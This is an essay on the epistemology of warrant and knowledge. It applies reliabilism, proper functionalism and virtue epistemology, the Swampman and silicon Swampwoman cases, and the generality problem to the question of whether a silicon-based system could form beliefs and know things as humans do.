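# Whether a silicon-based system forms beliefs in the same way as human beings, and what follows for its knowledge

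## Warrant, belief and the principle that raises the question

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, nearly always takes its examples from human beings. But the word "know" is not obviously restricted to creatures with carbon-based brains, and some philosophers have considered beings that think with silicon instead. Suppose a person knows that there is a ball in her hand, and a silicon being forms the same belief in the same way and in similar surroundings. It seems natural to infer that the silicon being knows it too. Whether this inference is good depends partly on what knowledge requires beyond true belief.

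### True belief and knowledge

Boyce and Moon illustrate the difference with two cases in *An Explanationist Defense of Proper Functionalism*. Wilma looks at a beagle in ordinary circumstances and believes that a beagle is there, and she knows it. Vivian's visual system is malfunctioning, though she is unaware of this. She hallucinates a pug and believes that there is a pug in front of her. A real pug happens to be sitting at her feet, where she does not see it. Vivian's belief is true only by luck, so she does not know that a pug is there.

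Epistemologists use "warrant" to mean whatever makes the difference between knowledge and mere true belief. Wilma's belief has warrant and Vivian's does not. The definition goes back to the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga. It deliberately leaves open what warrant consists in, and theories of warrant are attempts to specify it.

An obvious candidate for warrant is having good reasons. Until the 1960s most epistemologists took knowledge to be justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that this cannot be quite right. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, yet it is not knowledge. Philosophers now use "Gettier case" for any case in which a belief meets some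 proposed standard but is true only by accident. Most still think that knowledge requires justification, but they no longer think that justification is all there is to warrant.

Some authors, including Peter Graham, use "warrant" for a weaker property that comes in degrees, and Plantinga's books define it both as a matter of degree and as all-or-nothing. Boyce and Moon adopt the all-or-nothing sense, in which a true belief with warrant is knowledge. The inference about silicon beings also needs this sense, because its conclusion is that such a being has knowledge, not just a belief with some merit.

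### Three accounts of warrant

Reliabilists assess a belief by how often the process that produced it yields true beliefs. The classic statement is Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?", which concerns justification, though Frank Ramsey had proposed something similar for knowledge in 1931. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman began by observing that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. Suppose Arthur justifiably believes two things from which a third follows, but believes the third out of wishful thinking. His third belief is unjustified because the first two played no part in producing it. Goldman argued that perception, memory and careful reasoning differ from wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization because they mostly produce true beliefs. He left the required proportion vague,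 though it has to be well above one half. He added that when a belief rests on other beliefs, those must themselves be justified. Goldman also wanted to explain justification without using related notions such as evidence or rationality, so his theory uses only beliefs, causes and truth. It doesn't specify what the process must run on, so reliabilism seems to leave room for justified beliefs in a silicon-based system.

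Proper functionalists think that reliability is not enough. In *Proper Functionalism*, Boyce and Plantinga describe a man, Sam, with a rare kind of brain lesion. It gives him absurdly false beliefs, but one of the processes it sets off always produces the belief that one has a brain lesion. That process cannot go wrong, since only people with the lesion have it. Sam has no evidence of his condition, and it seems plain that he does not know about it. Boyce and Plantinga argue that his belief is true by accident, because his mind is not working as it is supposed to when it produces the belief. They call the specification of how a thing is supposed to work its design plan, which sets out what the thing should do in each circumstance and what purpose that serves. The phrase need not imply a conscious designer. A doctor who says that a heart is working as it should at 70 beats a minute already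 relies on the idea. Plantinga traces design plans to God, while Graham and Ruth Millikan trace them to evolution.

On Plantinga's theory, in the outline that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* gives, a belief has warrant if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. Properly functioning cognitive faculties produce the belief.
2. The purpose of those faculties is to produce true beliefs.
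3. The design plan is a good one: when such faculties work properly in the kind of environment they are meant for, there is a high objective probability that the resulting belief is true.
4. The believer is in that kind of environment.

Plantinga's *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) offers this only as a first approximation, and adds that the more firmly someone holds a belief that meets its four conditions, the more warrant, in the graded sense, the belief has. Plantinga later conceded that some Gettier cases still meet the four conditions, and he added a requirement about the believer's immediate surroundings.

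Ernest Sosa treats belief as a kind of attempt, which can succeed through skill or through luck. His standard example is an archer's shot, which is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. Likewise, knowledge is true belief whose truth manifests the believer's competence. A quiz-show contestant's lucky guess may be accurate, but it is far from apt, as Sosa explains in an interview with Marshall, in *the virtue epistemologist*. The attempt need not be deliberate. Sosa counts perception as aiming at accuracy, even though it represents a person's surroundings without anyone intending it to. A competence, on his view, is a disposition to succeed reliably when one is in proper shape and properly placed. For eyesight, that means something like being sober, alert and in good light. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, an overview of his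 work, distinguishes this basic or "animal" knowledge from "reflective" knowledge, which also requires a competent grasp of one's own competence.

Philosophers dispute how far Sosa's account differs from Plantinga's. Sosa can say that Sam's lesion gives Sam no knowledge because it is not a competence or faculty. But Plantinga replied in *Why We Need Proper Function* (1993) that a faculty is the sort of thing that can work properly or improperly, and that Sosa had therefore relied on proper function without acknowledging it.

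All three accounts give the right result about Vivian, because hallucination is unreliable, her vision is malfunctioning, and her competence does not explain why her belief is true. Distinguishing the accounts requires a creature that is reliably right but has no design plan.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson described such a creature in 1987, for a different purpose. In the story, which Language Log's *Retraction Watch* quotes at some length, Davidson is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The strike reduces his body to its elements and, entirely by coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica. The replica walks out of the swamp and moves into Davidson's house, and nobody can tell it from him. It seems to recognize his friends, greet them in English and write philosophy articles.

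Davidson thought there was a difference. In a passage quoted at the start of *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014), he writes that the replica "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". He did not see how it could mean anything by the sounds it makes, or have any thoughts. Davidson originally used Swampman to argue that physically matching a thinker is not enough to have a mind with contents.

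In 1993 Sosa used the story to test Plantinga's claim that warrant requires proper function. He was inclined to grant Swampman beliefs, and proposed that some of them could have warrant "not long after creation if not right away". Swampman looks at a tree, has the visual experience that Davidson would have had, and believes that there is a tree. Surely he could know it. Yet nobody designed him and he has no evolutionary history, so there seems to be no way his faculties are supposed to work. They are neither functioning properly nor malfunctioning. If Plantinga is right, then, Swampman knows nothing. Sosa himself proposed at the time that a belief is justified when it comes from intellectual virtues that produce a high ratio of true beliefs, and Swampman would seem to meet that standard easily.

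Plantinga gave two answers. First, he doubted that a being capable of belief could come into existence by chance. Sosa had anticipated this and argued that even a case that is not clearly possible damages a theory, in proportion to how plausible its possibility is. Plantinga replied that failing to see why something is impossible is not the same as seeing that it is possible. He wrote that he could not see why there couldn't be gold with an atomic weight of 14, but that not much followed from this. Second, he argued that if a believer can arise by chance, perhaps a believer with a design plan can too. If Swampman had a heart attack, it would be natural to say that his heart had malfunctioned.

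In the 1990s, James Taylor pointed out a problem with the second answer. If a creature can have a design plan that came from neither a designer nor a process like natural selection, it becomes hard to say how proper functionalism differs from reliabilism. Boyce and Moon, who defend proper functionalism, accept this point and do not adopt the second answer.

Boyce and Plantinga offer a third answer. If Swampman is possible and has no design plan, they argue, then there is no way he is supposed to form beliefs. Any true beliefs he forms are therefore true by accident, however reliably he forms them, and his case is much like a Gettier case. This answer is consistent, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who is not already a proper functionalist. A reliabilist will say that if a creature's eyes and brain reliably detect trees, it is no accident that its beliefs about trees are true, even if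 the creature itself came to exist by accident.

### The central intuition

None of these answers explains why it is so tempting to credit Swampman with knowledge. Boyce and Moon's *In Defense of Proper Functionalism* looks for the explanation in the wording of the philosophers who have told such stories. Taylor imagined a man called Theodore, who was created as an unintended side effect of somebody's action but acquires beliefs "as others do", through perception, reasoning, memory and testimony. Laurence BonJour imagined Frank, whose faculties arose by chance but who gets an education and a cognitively demanding job. BonJour wrote that Frank might be "indiscernible in every way from the rest of us" in his cognitive functioning. Both philosophers argue that because the creature thinks as ordinary people do, and ordinary people know things when they think that way, the creature knows things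 too.

Boyce and Moon call the principle underneath this reasoning the central intuition, or CI. In plain words:

> **CI:** If one subject's belief has warrant, and a second subject forms the same belief in the same way and in a relevantly similar environment, then the second subject's belief also has warrant.

Had Davidson survived in the swamp, he would have known by looking that there was a tree ahead of him. Swampman is in the same physical state that Davidson would have been in, and he comes to believe there is a tree in the same way and in the same swamp. By CI, Swampman's belief therefore has warrant. This result does not depend on designers or ancestors, and it fits how people actually react. Boyce and Moon ask the reader to become fully convinced that nothing in Swampman has a proper function, not even his heart, and then to picture him walking about and holding conversations. People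 are still inclined to say that he knows things.

CI also fits a case from Richard Feldman. Two scientists build a creature called Igor and carelessly leave him prone to hasty generalization. A brain lesion then makes him check several examples before he draws a conclusion. Igor now reasons well, though contrary to his design, and most people will want to say his conclusions can be knowledge. CI accounts for this because he now reasons as careful human beings do.

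CI also implies that if a belief lacks warrant for one subject, it lacks warrant for any other subject who forms it in the same way in relevantly similar surroundings. If the second subject had warrant, CI would imply that the first did too, which contradicts the assumption.

Boyce and Moon intend CI as a report of an untutored reaction, and they deliberately leave two of its phrases vague. They go on to argue, by counterexample, that CI is false.

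One unclear phrase in CI is "in the same way". Wilma and Vivian both form a belief about a dog based on how things look to them. They form their beliefs in the same way under that description, but not under one that mentions whether a dog is causing the experience. CI has no definite consequences until we specify which description counts. Boyce and Moon require only that a difference in design plan or species not by itself make two ways of forming a belief different. Without this restriction, a proper functionalist could say that Swampman does not form beliefs in Davidson's way simply because Davidson has a design plan and Swampman has none. CI would then no longer explain why the case seems to count against proper functionalism.

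The other phrase is "relevantly similar environments". An example from *Warrant and Proper Function* shows why CI needs a clause like this. A person whose mind is working perfectly wakes up on a planet where the elephants are invisible to human beings and give off radiation that makes human beings believe a trumpet is sounding nearby. An elephant passes, and the visitor forms that belief. Even if a trumpet really is sounding nearby, inside a soundproof booth, the visitor does not know it, because the environment is wrong for the visitor's faculties. But no two environments are exactly alike, and Plantinga admits that, for his own environmental condition, there is no precise answer to how similar they must be.

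The vagueness matters little for Swampman. He is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson in the same place, so he matches Davidson on any description that leaves out history. Such a match is not guaranteed for a being with a silicon brain, such as Swampwoman, who is also created by lightning.

### What has to be settled for a silicon system

CI applies to a silicon system only if the system has beliefs, because warrant is a property of beliefs. Davidson denied that Swampman, his imagined duplicate, would have thoughts, and philosophers who tie the content of a mental state to its history or function tend to agree with him. Boyce and Moon set this dispute aside and address the many who think that Swampman would have beliefs. The dispute is harder to set aside for a silicon system, which lacks the physical match with a human being that makes Swampman a persuasive candidate. But an engineered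 system that has operated in the world for some time has a history, so Davidson's reason for denying thoughts to Swampman does not automatically apply to it.

If the system does have beliefs, whether it forms them in the same way as people do depends on how the process is described, which CI does not specify. A silicon system might draw the same conclusions as a person from what it senses but by different steps, or it might follow the same steps and differ only in the material that carries them out.

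Suppose the system forms beliefs in the same way as human beings, in whatever respect matters. The warrant of human beliefs then carries over to the system's matching beliefs only if CI is true. If Boyce and Moon's counterexamples to CI succeed, even a perfect match would leave open whether the system knows anything.

A silicon system may not need to form beliefs as humans do in order to have knowledge. CI applies only to subjects who form a belief in the same way, and none of the three accounts of warrant requires a knower to resemble a human being. Reliabilism requires only a process that mostly yields truths, and Sosa's account requires only a competence, whoever or whatever has it. Plantinga allows that the elephant planet might have natives whose cognitive powers differ from human ones and suit the place, so that they can perceive the elephants. Their beliefs would then have warrant,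 though the human visitor's do not. A silicon system that forms its beliefs in a thoroughly inhuman way might therefore know a great deal or nothing, and CI would not settle which.

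## A being with a silicon brain: the Swampwoman case

Michael Bergmann invented Swampwoman in *Justification without Awareness* (2006), while defending proper functionalism against the Swampman objection. Her brain and nervous system are silicon, but Bergmann's main aim was to show that when people judge whether an accidental creature's beliefs are justified, they rely on some idea of how the creature is supposed to work.

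Bergmann's theory concerns justification, not warrant. He means an objective kind of justification. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a justified belief in this sense has to fit the believer's evidence, and someone can blamelessly hold a belief that does not fit. Bergmann thinks that knowledge requires this kind of justification. Like Plantinga, he requires proper function, an aim at truth and a good design plan, but he leaves out Plantinga's requirement about the believer's environment and adds that the believer must not take the belief to be defeated. A person whose mind works properly therefore still has justified beliefs if a demon starts feeding her misleading experiences. Boyce and Moon extend his argument to warrant, since most epistemologists hold that a belief without justification cannot be knowledge.

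### Touch, smell and hardness

The argument begins with a human being who picks up a billiard ball. The tactile experience automatically leads her to believe that she is holding a smallish, hard, round object. This belief response is unlearned, because she did not first have to find out by some other means that such sensations go with hard, round things. The belief fits the experience, whereas it would not fit the experience of smelling a meadow full of flowers.

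Bergmann denies that touch is inherently better suited than smell to indicating hardness. He describes a species whose members, when they grip a billiard ball, have the experience that human beings have when they smell a meadow, and automatically believe that they are holding a smallish, hard, round object. He argues that this belief fits the smell experience for them. Which belief fits which experience is therefore contingent and can differ from one possible species to another.

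In *The Philosophy of Reid*, a collection that includes his *Inquiry* of 1764, Thomas Reid argues that hardness is the firm cohesion of a body's parts, and that the sensation of touch does not resemble it. Nor can anyone work out by reasoning from the sensation alone that a body is hard. Reid concludes that the sensation is a "natural sign" of hardness, which brings hardness to mind much as the word "gold" brings the metal to mind, except that the link comes from the mind's original constitution, not from custom. He thinks nobody can say why a smell, a taste or a sound could not have indicated hardness instead. Reid was explaining where the belief in hardness comes from. Bergmann adds that such a belief could be a good one even when formed on a floral smell, for creatures who are supposed to respond that way.

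Bergmann allows that some qualities may be exceptions. Fumerton gives the example of sourness in his review of Bergmann's book, also titled *Justification Without Awareness*. Perhaps the concept of being sour involves the taste of something like a lemon, in which case that taste might indicate sourness for any creature able to think about sourness. Bergmann thinks shape and hardness are different, but Fumerton disagrees because he holds that our whole understanding of physical objects depends on our grasp of how they appear to us. He also points out an awkward consequence of Bergmann's theory. If a demon had designed people to form false beliefs about their surroundings, those beliefs would be unjustified even if they were based on exactly the sensory evidence we have.

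Some of Bergmann's opponents hold that two believers in the same internal states must have the same justified beliefs. If they are right, and Swampwoman's experiences and other mental states match a human being's, her belief about the ball is justified whenever the human being's is, regardless of her silicon brain or her design plan.

Someone can also accept that fittingness is contingent without becoming a proper functionalist. Boyce and Moon list John Greco and Peter Markie among those who accept this. Greco explains knowledge in terms of intellectual ability, and Markie has used a version of the Swampman objection against proper functionalism. Reliabilists can accept it too, since a floral smell might be a reliable sign of billiard balls for one species and not for another.

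### Two readings of Swampwoman

Lightning strikes a swamp, and the matter there happens to form a woman. She looks and behaves almost exactly like a human being, but her brain and nervous system are silicon. In the dark, she grips a billiard ball and has the same tactile experience a human would have. Without having learned to, she responds by believing that there is a smallish, hard, round object in her hand.

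Bergmann also asks us to consider silicon creatures of the same physiological type that have what he calls design plan B. They are not supposed to respond to that tactile experience with that belief. Suppose, for example, that they form the belief in response to the floral smell, and form some other belief when they feel a billiard ball. We can then think of Swampwoman either as having the human design plan and working properly, or as having design plan B and malfunctioning.

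Human readers tend to think that Swampwoman is working properly. According to Bergmann, that is because they impose their own design plan on her. Silicon creatures with design plan B would impose theirs and consider her defective. Nothing about Swampwoman herself seems to favor either reading. She came about by accident, so she has no history that could settle the question, and her feelings and beliefs are the same on both readings.

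Bergmann argues that if we assign her no design plan, no response of hers to the experience would be fitting, so her belief about the ball is not justified. Swampman also came into existence by accident, so the same reasoning implies that his beliefs are not justified either.

But Bergmann also sees reasons to think that proper function does apply to Swampman. Swampman's heart and lungs seem healthy, which suggests that they are working as they are supposed to. His DNA is like ours, so it is natural to count him as human and to think that he is supposed to function as humans do. Bergmann doesn't settle the question, but he claims that our judgments about whether Swampman has justified beliefs "waver together" with our judgments about whether proper function applies to him. If so, the case does not separate justification from proper function. Tolly (2021), in *Swampman*, reads Bergmann as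 allowing a proper functionalist to say that Swampman has a normal human design plan. Swampman would then not be a counterexample, but the proper functionalist would face Taylor's problem of explaining how the resulting theory differs from reliabilism.

The step from having no design plan to having no fitting response follows if design plans make responses fitting, but a reliabilist denies that they do. The reliabilist can say that Swampwoman's belief fits her experience because, given how her nervous system happens to work, she mostly has that experience when she is holding something hard and round. Contingency alone does not decide between these explanations, so Bergmann's argument depends heavily on his description of how our intuitions change.

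### Boyce and Moon's diagnosis

Boyce and Moon think this description is wrong. People remain inclined to credit Swampman with knowledge even after convincing themselves that nothing in him has a proper function. Feldman's Igor, who reasons carefully only because of a brain lesion, is a further problem for Bergmann. Boyce and Moon add that Igor's makers may have cobbled him together from parts of several animal species, which makes it hard to maintain that people are tacitly treating him as a healthy human being. People should think that he is malfunctioning, or that proper function does not apply to him, but they still want to say that his careful conclusions have warrant.

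A referee for Boyce and Moon's paper did not have these reactions. Boyce and Moon reply that their main defense of proper functionalism does not require Bergmann to be mistaken. Their psychological claim that CI drives the reactions also rests on thin evidence. Tolly calls it anecdotal because it consists of remarks by the philosophers who proposed the cases.

According to CI, warrant carries over from one subject to another who forms the same belief in the same way and in a relevantly similar environment. Boyce and Moon think people are unsure about Swampwoman because the story gives them mixed information about whether she forms her belief as a human being would. Her appearance and behavior suggest that she does, which makes people somewhat inclined to say that her belief has warrant. The silicon makes them less sure, because the physical processes in her nervous system may not be similar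 enough to ours. Swampman doesn't raise this doubt, because he matches a human being molecule for molecule.

The silicon species adds to the doubt, because its members typically respond to their experiences quite differently from human beings, and Swampwoman shares their physiology. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because Swampwoman does not respond to the ball as a normal member of the species would and so presumably differs from normal members internally.

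A silicon creature with design plan B might, through some malfunction, form the belief about the ball on the basis of touch. In Bergmann's story, this belief would not be justified, and Boyce and Moon take it to lack warrant. They then apply CI*, the mirror image of CI, according to which a lack of warrant also carries over under the same conditions.

CI* follows from CI because if one subject forms a belief in the same way as another, the second also forms it in the same way as the first. CI can therefore be applied starting from either subject, so among subjects who form the same belief in the same way and in similar surroundings, either all have warrant or none do.

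This makes Swampwoman a difficult case for CI. A human being who believes by touch that she is holding a ball has warrant, and we can grant that the malfunctioning silicon creature does not. If Swampwoman formed her belief in the same way as both of them, and in similar surroundings, CI would imply that her belief has warrant and CI* would imply that it doesn't. A defender of CI must therefore say that she forms the belief differently from at least one of them, or revise one of those two judgments about warrant. Her silicon brain makes it easier to say that she differs from the human being.

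A reliabilist might prefer to revise the judgment about the silicon creature. Its situation is a lot like Igor's, since a malfunction has led it to respond as human beings do. If the feel of a billiard ball reliably goes with hard, round objects for the creature too, it's not obvious what is wrong with its belief.

### Separating the silicon from the species

Swampwoman differs from Swampman in that her nervous system is silicon and there is a silicon species to compare her with. Three variants of the story help to separate these two factors.

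Suppose first that a silicon woman walks out of the swamp, grips the ball and forms the belief, but the story includes no other silicon creatures. There is then no malfunctioning creature to compare her with under CI*, and the only design plan available is the human one. On either account, people should be more willing to credit her with knowledge than they are in Bergmann's version. Some doubt may well remain. Bergmann could explain it as doubt about whether she is the kind of creature to which the human design plan applies, while Boyce and Moon could explain it as doubt about what happens in her nervous system between the sensation and the belief.

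Suppose that the woman from the swamp is carbon, an exact physical duplicate of a human woman, and that somewhere there is a carbon-based alien species, physically very like us, whose normal members base the belief about the ball on a floral smell rather than on touch. Her material no longer gives any reason to doubt that she is human, but both of Bergmann's readings are still available, since she might be a healthy human being or a defective alien. His argument therefore does not need silicon, which seems to serve mainly to make us less ready to assume that anyone who looks human is human. One could add the same alien species to the original Swampman story without changing anything about Swampman.

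The carbon version of Bergmann's case challenges CI more strongly than his original. In it, a malfunction gives an alien exactly the physical process that takes humans from touch to belief. Boyce and Moon do not count a mere difference in species or design plan as a difference in how a belief is formed, and here there is no difference in material either. If the surroundings are also similar, either the alien's belief has warrant after all or CI is false. Boyce and Moon's own counterexample has the same structure, though it concerns infants and a hidden ball.

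The last variant is a silicon functional duplicate. Bergmann's Swampwoman shares a human being's outward behavior, one experience and one belief, but the steps connecting them could be quite different. In this variant, each of her internal states has the same causal role as a corresponding state in some human being, and only the material differs. What she senses leads to the same beliefs as it would in that human, through the same sequence of states, and this would still be true if she had been holding a pebble or a sponge.

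Bergmann's account gives no reason for this extra information to matter, unless it makes her seem more human. Causal roles do not determine how a creature is supposed to work, and the states of a malfunctioning silicon creature could play the same roles. Boyce and Moon's account implies that people should become more inclined to say that she knows there is a ball in her hand, because they have learned something about how she came to believe it. This seems more plausible, because it would be strange to discover that her nervous system matches a person's state for state and regard this as irrelevant to what she knows.

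It is less clear whether the functional duplicate forms her belief "in the same way" in the sense that CI requires. Tolly suggests that CI's two similarity clauses together require both subjects to have the same dispositions before and during the formation of the belief, and he expects Boyce and Moon to agree. A functional duplicate plausibly meets this requirement, at least if only dispositions that bear on her beliefs count. But Tolly presents it as necessary for sameness, not sufficient. In their counterexample, Boyce and Moon treat the absence of any intrinsic difference between the relevant physical processes as sufficient. The functional duplicate fails that condition because silicon is not neural tissue, so neither condition settles whether she forms her belief in the same way.

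Boyce and Moon write that once we learn about the silicon, we are "not certain" whether Swampwoman's processes are similar enough to ours, which they say explains why our intuition about her is weaker than our intuition about Swampman. They do not argue that silicon rules out forming beliefs in the same way, or say how similar the processes would have to be. Silicon is not an obstacle to knowledge on their own theory either. In their later chapter, they hold that warrant requires properly functioning faculties with a truth-aimed design plan. If Swampwoman has no design plan, her belief lacks warrant on this view, but so would the belief of a flesh-and-blood creature that came out of the swamp without one.

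We are uncertain about Swampwoman partly because we don't know how her nervous system works, and learning that she is a functional duplicate would remove much of that ignorance. But even if we knew everything about her nervous system, we could still be unsure whether a difference in material is enough to make her way of forming beliefs different from a human's.

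## When do two beliefs count as formed in the same way?

Whether Swampwoman forms her belief about the ball in the same way as a human being depends on how we describe the process, so to apply CI to her we need a principled way to choose a description. Reliabilists have needed one since 1979, because without it their theory implies nothing about particular beliefs.

### The generality problem

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the standard example. Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and comes to believe there is a maple tree near the house. Light reaches her eyes, a series of events in her brain follows, and the belief results. That series happens only once, so it makes little sense to ask how often it leads to the truth. Only a kind of process, which can happen again, has a success rate. Philosophers call the single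 occurrence a token and the kind a type.

The particular process that formed Smith's belief belongs to endlessly many types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of judging that a maple is nearby from a distinctively maple-like look, which is much more reliable. It is also a case of identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, though here the obstruction is a window. A reliabilist who thinks that Smith's belief is justified has to explain which type's reliability counts. This is the generality problem, which Goldman himself raised in 1979 and Feldman made prominent in 1985.

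Feldman described two ways to get the answer wrong. A type can be so narrow that it has only one instance. "Forming a belief about a maple at that window at that moment" has a success rate of 100 percent if Smith is right and zero if she is wrong, so typing beliefs this narrowly would make every true belief perfectly justified. A type can also be so broad that it lumps good and bad beliefs together. "Believing something after a quick glance" includes both the belief that there is a tree in the yard, which someone can learn from a glance, and a belief about exactly how many leaves it has, which they can't.

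Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle, so that nobody can pick whichever type gives the desired answer in each case. Its verdicts must be plausible. It must also not bring in a rival theory, for example by recognizing only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". After reviewing the proposals available in 1998, they called the prospects "worse than bleak". They did not think deferring to science would help, since a typical visual process is at once electrochemical, organic, perceptual and visual, all respectable scientific kinds. A silicon system might go through a perceptual or visual process, but presumably not an organic one, so the choice of science could settle whether it forms beliefs as people do.

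Lyons points out in *Cognitive Processes for Epistemologists* that many epistemologists who reject reliabilism still think a belief's causal history affects its justification. They may hold, for instance, that a belief due to open-mindedness is better than one due to partisanship. They too need to know when two histories are of the same kind, and so does anyone who relies on CI. Lyons adds that sorting environments is a separate problem from sorting processes, and he expects it to be substantially harder. A process might be reliable within a mile of here, unreliable within ten miles, and reliable again within a thousand. CI's clause about "relevantly similar environments" raises the same problem for both carbon and silicon creatures.

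### Beebe's answer

James Beebe proposed a solution in 2004 that Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, set out and criticize. It starts from the neuroscientist David Marr's idea that a full explanation of an information-processing system has three levels. The computational level specifies what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level specifies the procedure it uses, and the implementational level specifies the physical parts that carry the procedure out. Beebe holds that the relevant type for a token process can include only processes that

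1. solve the same information-processing problem,
2. use the same procedure, or algorithm, to solve it, and
3. run on the same cognitive architecture, meaning the same complete set of basic cognitive capacities.

Beebe leaves out physical implementation on purpose. In a passage that Kampa quotes in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, he appeals to the "multiple realizability" of process types, the idea that physically different systems can carry out the same type of process. He thinks this is why cognitive scientists leave many physical details out of their descriptions of what a system does. Dutant and Olsson agree with him this far, since they find it difficult to see how a purely physical description of a process could bear on whether such processes generally lead to true beliefs.

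A silicon system and a human being can therefore jointly meet all three conditions. But Beebe's reason for ignoring the material depends on the assumption that silicon could carry out a human belief-forming process, which someone who thinks neural tissue is essential to thought would deny.

The three conditions still leave too many types. If a certain visual process satisfies them, so does the same process "in middle-aged men on Wednesdays". Beebe therefore adds a statistical step. Take the broadest type *T* that meets the conditions, and consider some further feature *F*, such as good light. *F* is statistically relevant if it changes the probability that the resulting belief is true:

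P(true | *T* and *F*) ≠ P(true | *T*)

We divide the type whenever a feature is relevant, and we stop when no further division would make a difference. The relevant type is the broadest class that needs no further division. Good light and short distance presumably improve vision, so they become part of the type, but whether it is Wednesday presumably has no effect, so we leave it out.

This step means that what a system is made of can matter again. Suppose that silicon systems running some visual algorithm were right more often than brains running it. "Made of silicon" would then be statistically relevant, and under Beebe's rule we could not group both under a single type with one success rate. If the two were equally reliable, the material would be irrelevant, just as it is irrelevant whether a belief is formed on a Wednesday.

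### The collapse into truth, and a repair

Dutant and Olsson show that the statistical step is fatal to Beebe's rule, because any type the rule selects is perfectly reliable if the belief is true and perfectly unreliable if it is false. Suppose that a type has five instances, three of which produce true beliefs and two of which produce false ones, so that its reliability is 0.6. Separating the true beliefs from the false ones gives two classes with reliabilities of 1 and 0. No division could be more statistically relevant, so the rule requires this one. The same reasoning applies to any type that has produced both true and false beliefs. A man who believes out of wishful thinking that he will recover, and happens to be right, would therefore be justified.

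They consider several ways to avoid this result. We could count only features that move a type across the threshold for being reliable, but sorting beliefs by truth will do that too. Requiring a large change in reliability does not help either. In a mixed type, the reliability of either the true beliefs or the false ones differs from the average by at least one half, so any standard that requires a smaller change still allows sorting by truth.

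Banning divisions between ways of forming beliefs that mention whether the belief is true is more promising, but it may still allow divisions that make a bad method count as reliable. Suppose Smith calls every tree with fairly big leaves a maple. She will be right much more often near maples, and "near maples" does not obviously mention truth. Her method is still bad, and it seems wrong to count her belief as justified because of where she is standing.

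To fix this problem, Kampa counts a subclass as admissible only if it is more specific than the larger class in the problem solved, the procedure used or the kind of cognitive system that runs it. The five beliefs above do not differ in these respects, so they stay together and the type keeps its reliability of 0.6. Under the same restriction, a difference in material alone, such as being made of silicon, is no longer a reason to divide a type, even if success rates happen to differ with the material.

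The restriction faces an obvious objection. Sunshine and fog surely affect how good a visual belief is, yet they do not seem to change the problem, the procedure or the system. Kampa replies that they change the inputs, which help to define the problem. Someone who sees a duck on a clear day is solving a more specific problem than "perceiving something". But a camera does not deliver the same raw signals as an eye, so this reply could again imply that silicon systems and people form beliefs in different ways. Kampa suggests in a footnote that we could count inputs only after the system has applied concepts to them. A person and a machine that both register something as mauve would then have the same input, however they came to register it.

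Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, argues that Kampa's repair fails because, depending on how it is interpreted, it either makes types far too narrow or leaves the implications of reliabilism as unclear as before. The worry about narrowness looks reasonable, given how heavily Kampa relies on the inputs.

### Three ways of multiplying

Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, also classifies processes by algorithm, but he does without Beebe's statistical step. He begins with multiplication. To multiply 23 by 14, a system could

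- find the entry for 23 × 14 in a very large stored table and read off 322,
- start from zero and add 23 fourteen times, or
- use the partial-products method that most people learn at school, which involves working out 4 × 23 = 92, then 1 × 23 shifted one place to the left, or 230, and adding the two.

All three compute the same function, since they pair the same inputs with the same outputs, but they are different algorithms because they do so by different steps. Lyons argues that psychologists are usually drawing this distinction when they ask whether two tasks involve the same process. For example, they widely agree that people can read a word aloud either by looking up the whole word in memory or by converting its letters into sounds. There may therefore be no single human way of forming a given belief, and a silicon system might match one human route and not another.

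Ordinary words for thinking are often too general to identify a specific algorithm. "Deduction", for example, names a task that can be done in different ways. One person might test an argument by applying the rules of logic step by step. Another might spend a few tenths of a second trying to imagine a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, and accept the argument if nothing comes to mind. Both are deducing, and they may reach the same conclusion from the same premises. So if we learn that a machine also performs deductions, we learn very little about whether it does so as people do.

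Conee and Feldman's example shows why the steps matter. Smith and Jones look at the same elm leaf, which has a distinctive number of notches, and both conclude that the tree is an elm. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine, and believes for no reason that nine indicates an elm. If we considered only the leaf and the resulting belief, we could not tell the two processes apart, but process reliabilism should take this kind of difference into account.

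Algorithms alone are not enough to distinguish types of process. People may reason by the same steps when drunk as when sober, but less reliably. Lyons therefore adds parameters, which are general psychological variables that systematically affect processing, such as attention, mood, the contrast of the image on the retina, or the number of distracting objects. A parameter may change which inputs the algorithm tends to receive, or add noise, so that the same input does not always lead to the same output. On his account, two token processes are of the same type if and only if they have the same complete algorithmic description and the same parameter values.

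To keep types from becoming absurdly narrow, Lyons counts a variable as a parameter only if psychological laws describe its effects on the algorithm. Presumably no such laws cover the day of the week, so beliefs formed on Wednesdays don't get a type of their own. The truth of the resulting belief is not a parameter either, because it doesn't influence the processing. Lyons's account therefore avoids the division that ruined Beebe's proposal. Suppose someone "multiplies" numbers by adding them. She gets 2 × 2 right, but Lyons's account puts this answer in the same type as her belief that 3 × 5 is 8, and neither belief is justified.

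If a bird-watcher uses one algorithm for all birds but is much better with some species than with others, Lyons has to say in at least some such cases that all her identifications are equally justified, and some reliabilists disagree. Another problem is that if parameters such as noise vary continuously, hardly any two processes will have exactly the same values. This is not a serious problem for Lyons, because he thinks reliability depends on what would happen in other cases as well as on the actual record. It is more serious for CI, which is about two subjects who form a belief in the same way and so would hardly ever apply. Lyons mentions that one could use ranges of values instead, and anyone who wants to combine his account with CI should probably do that.

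### What this implies about hardware

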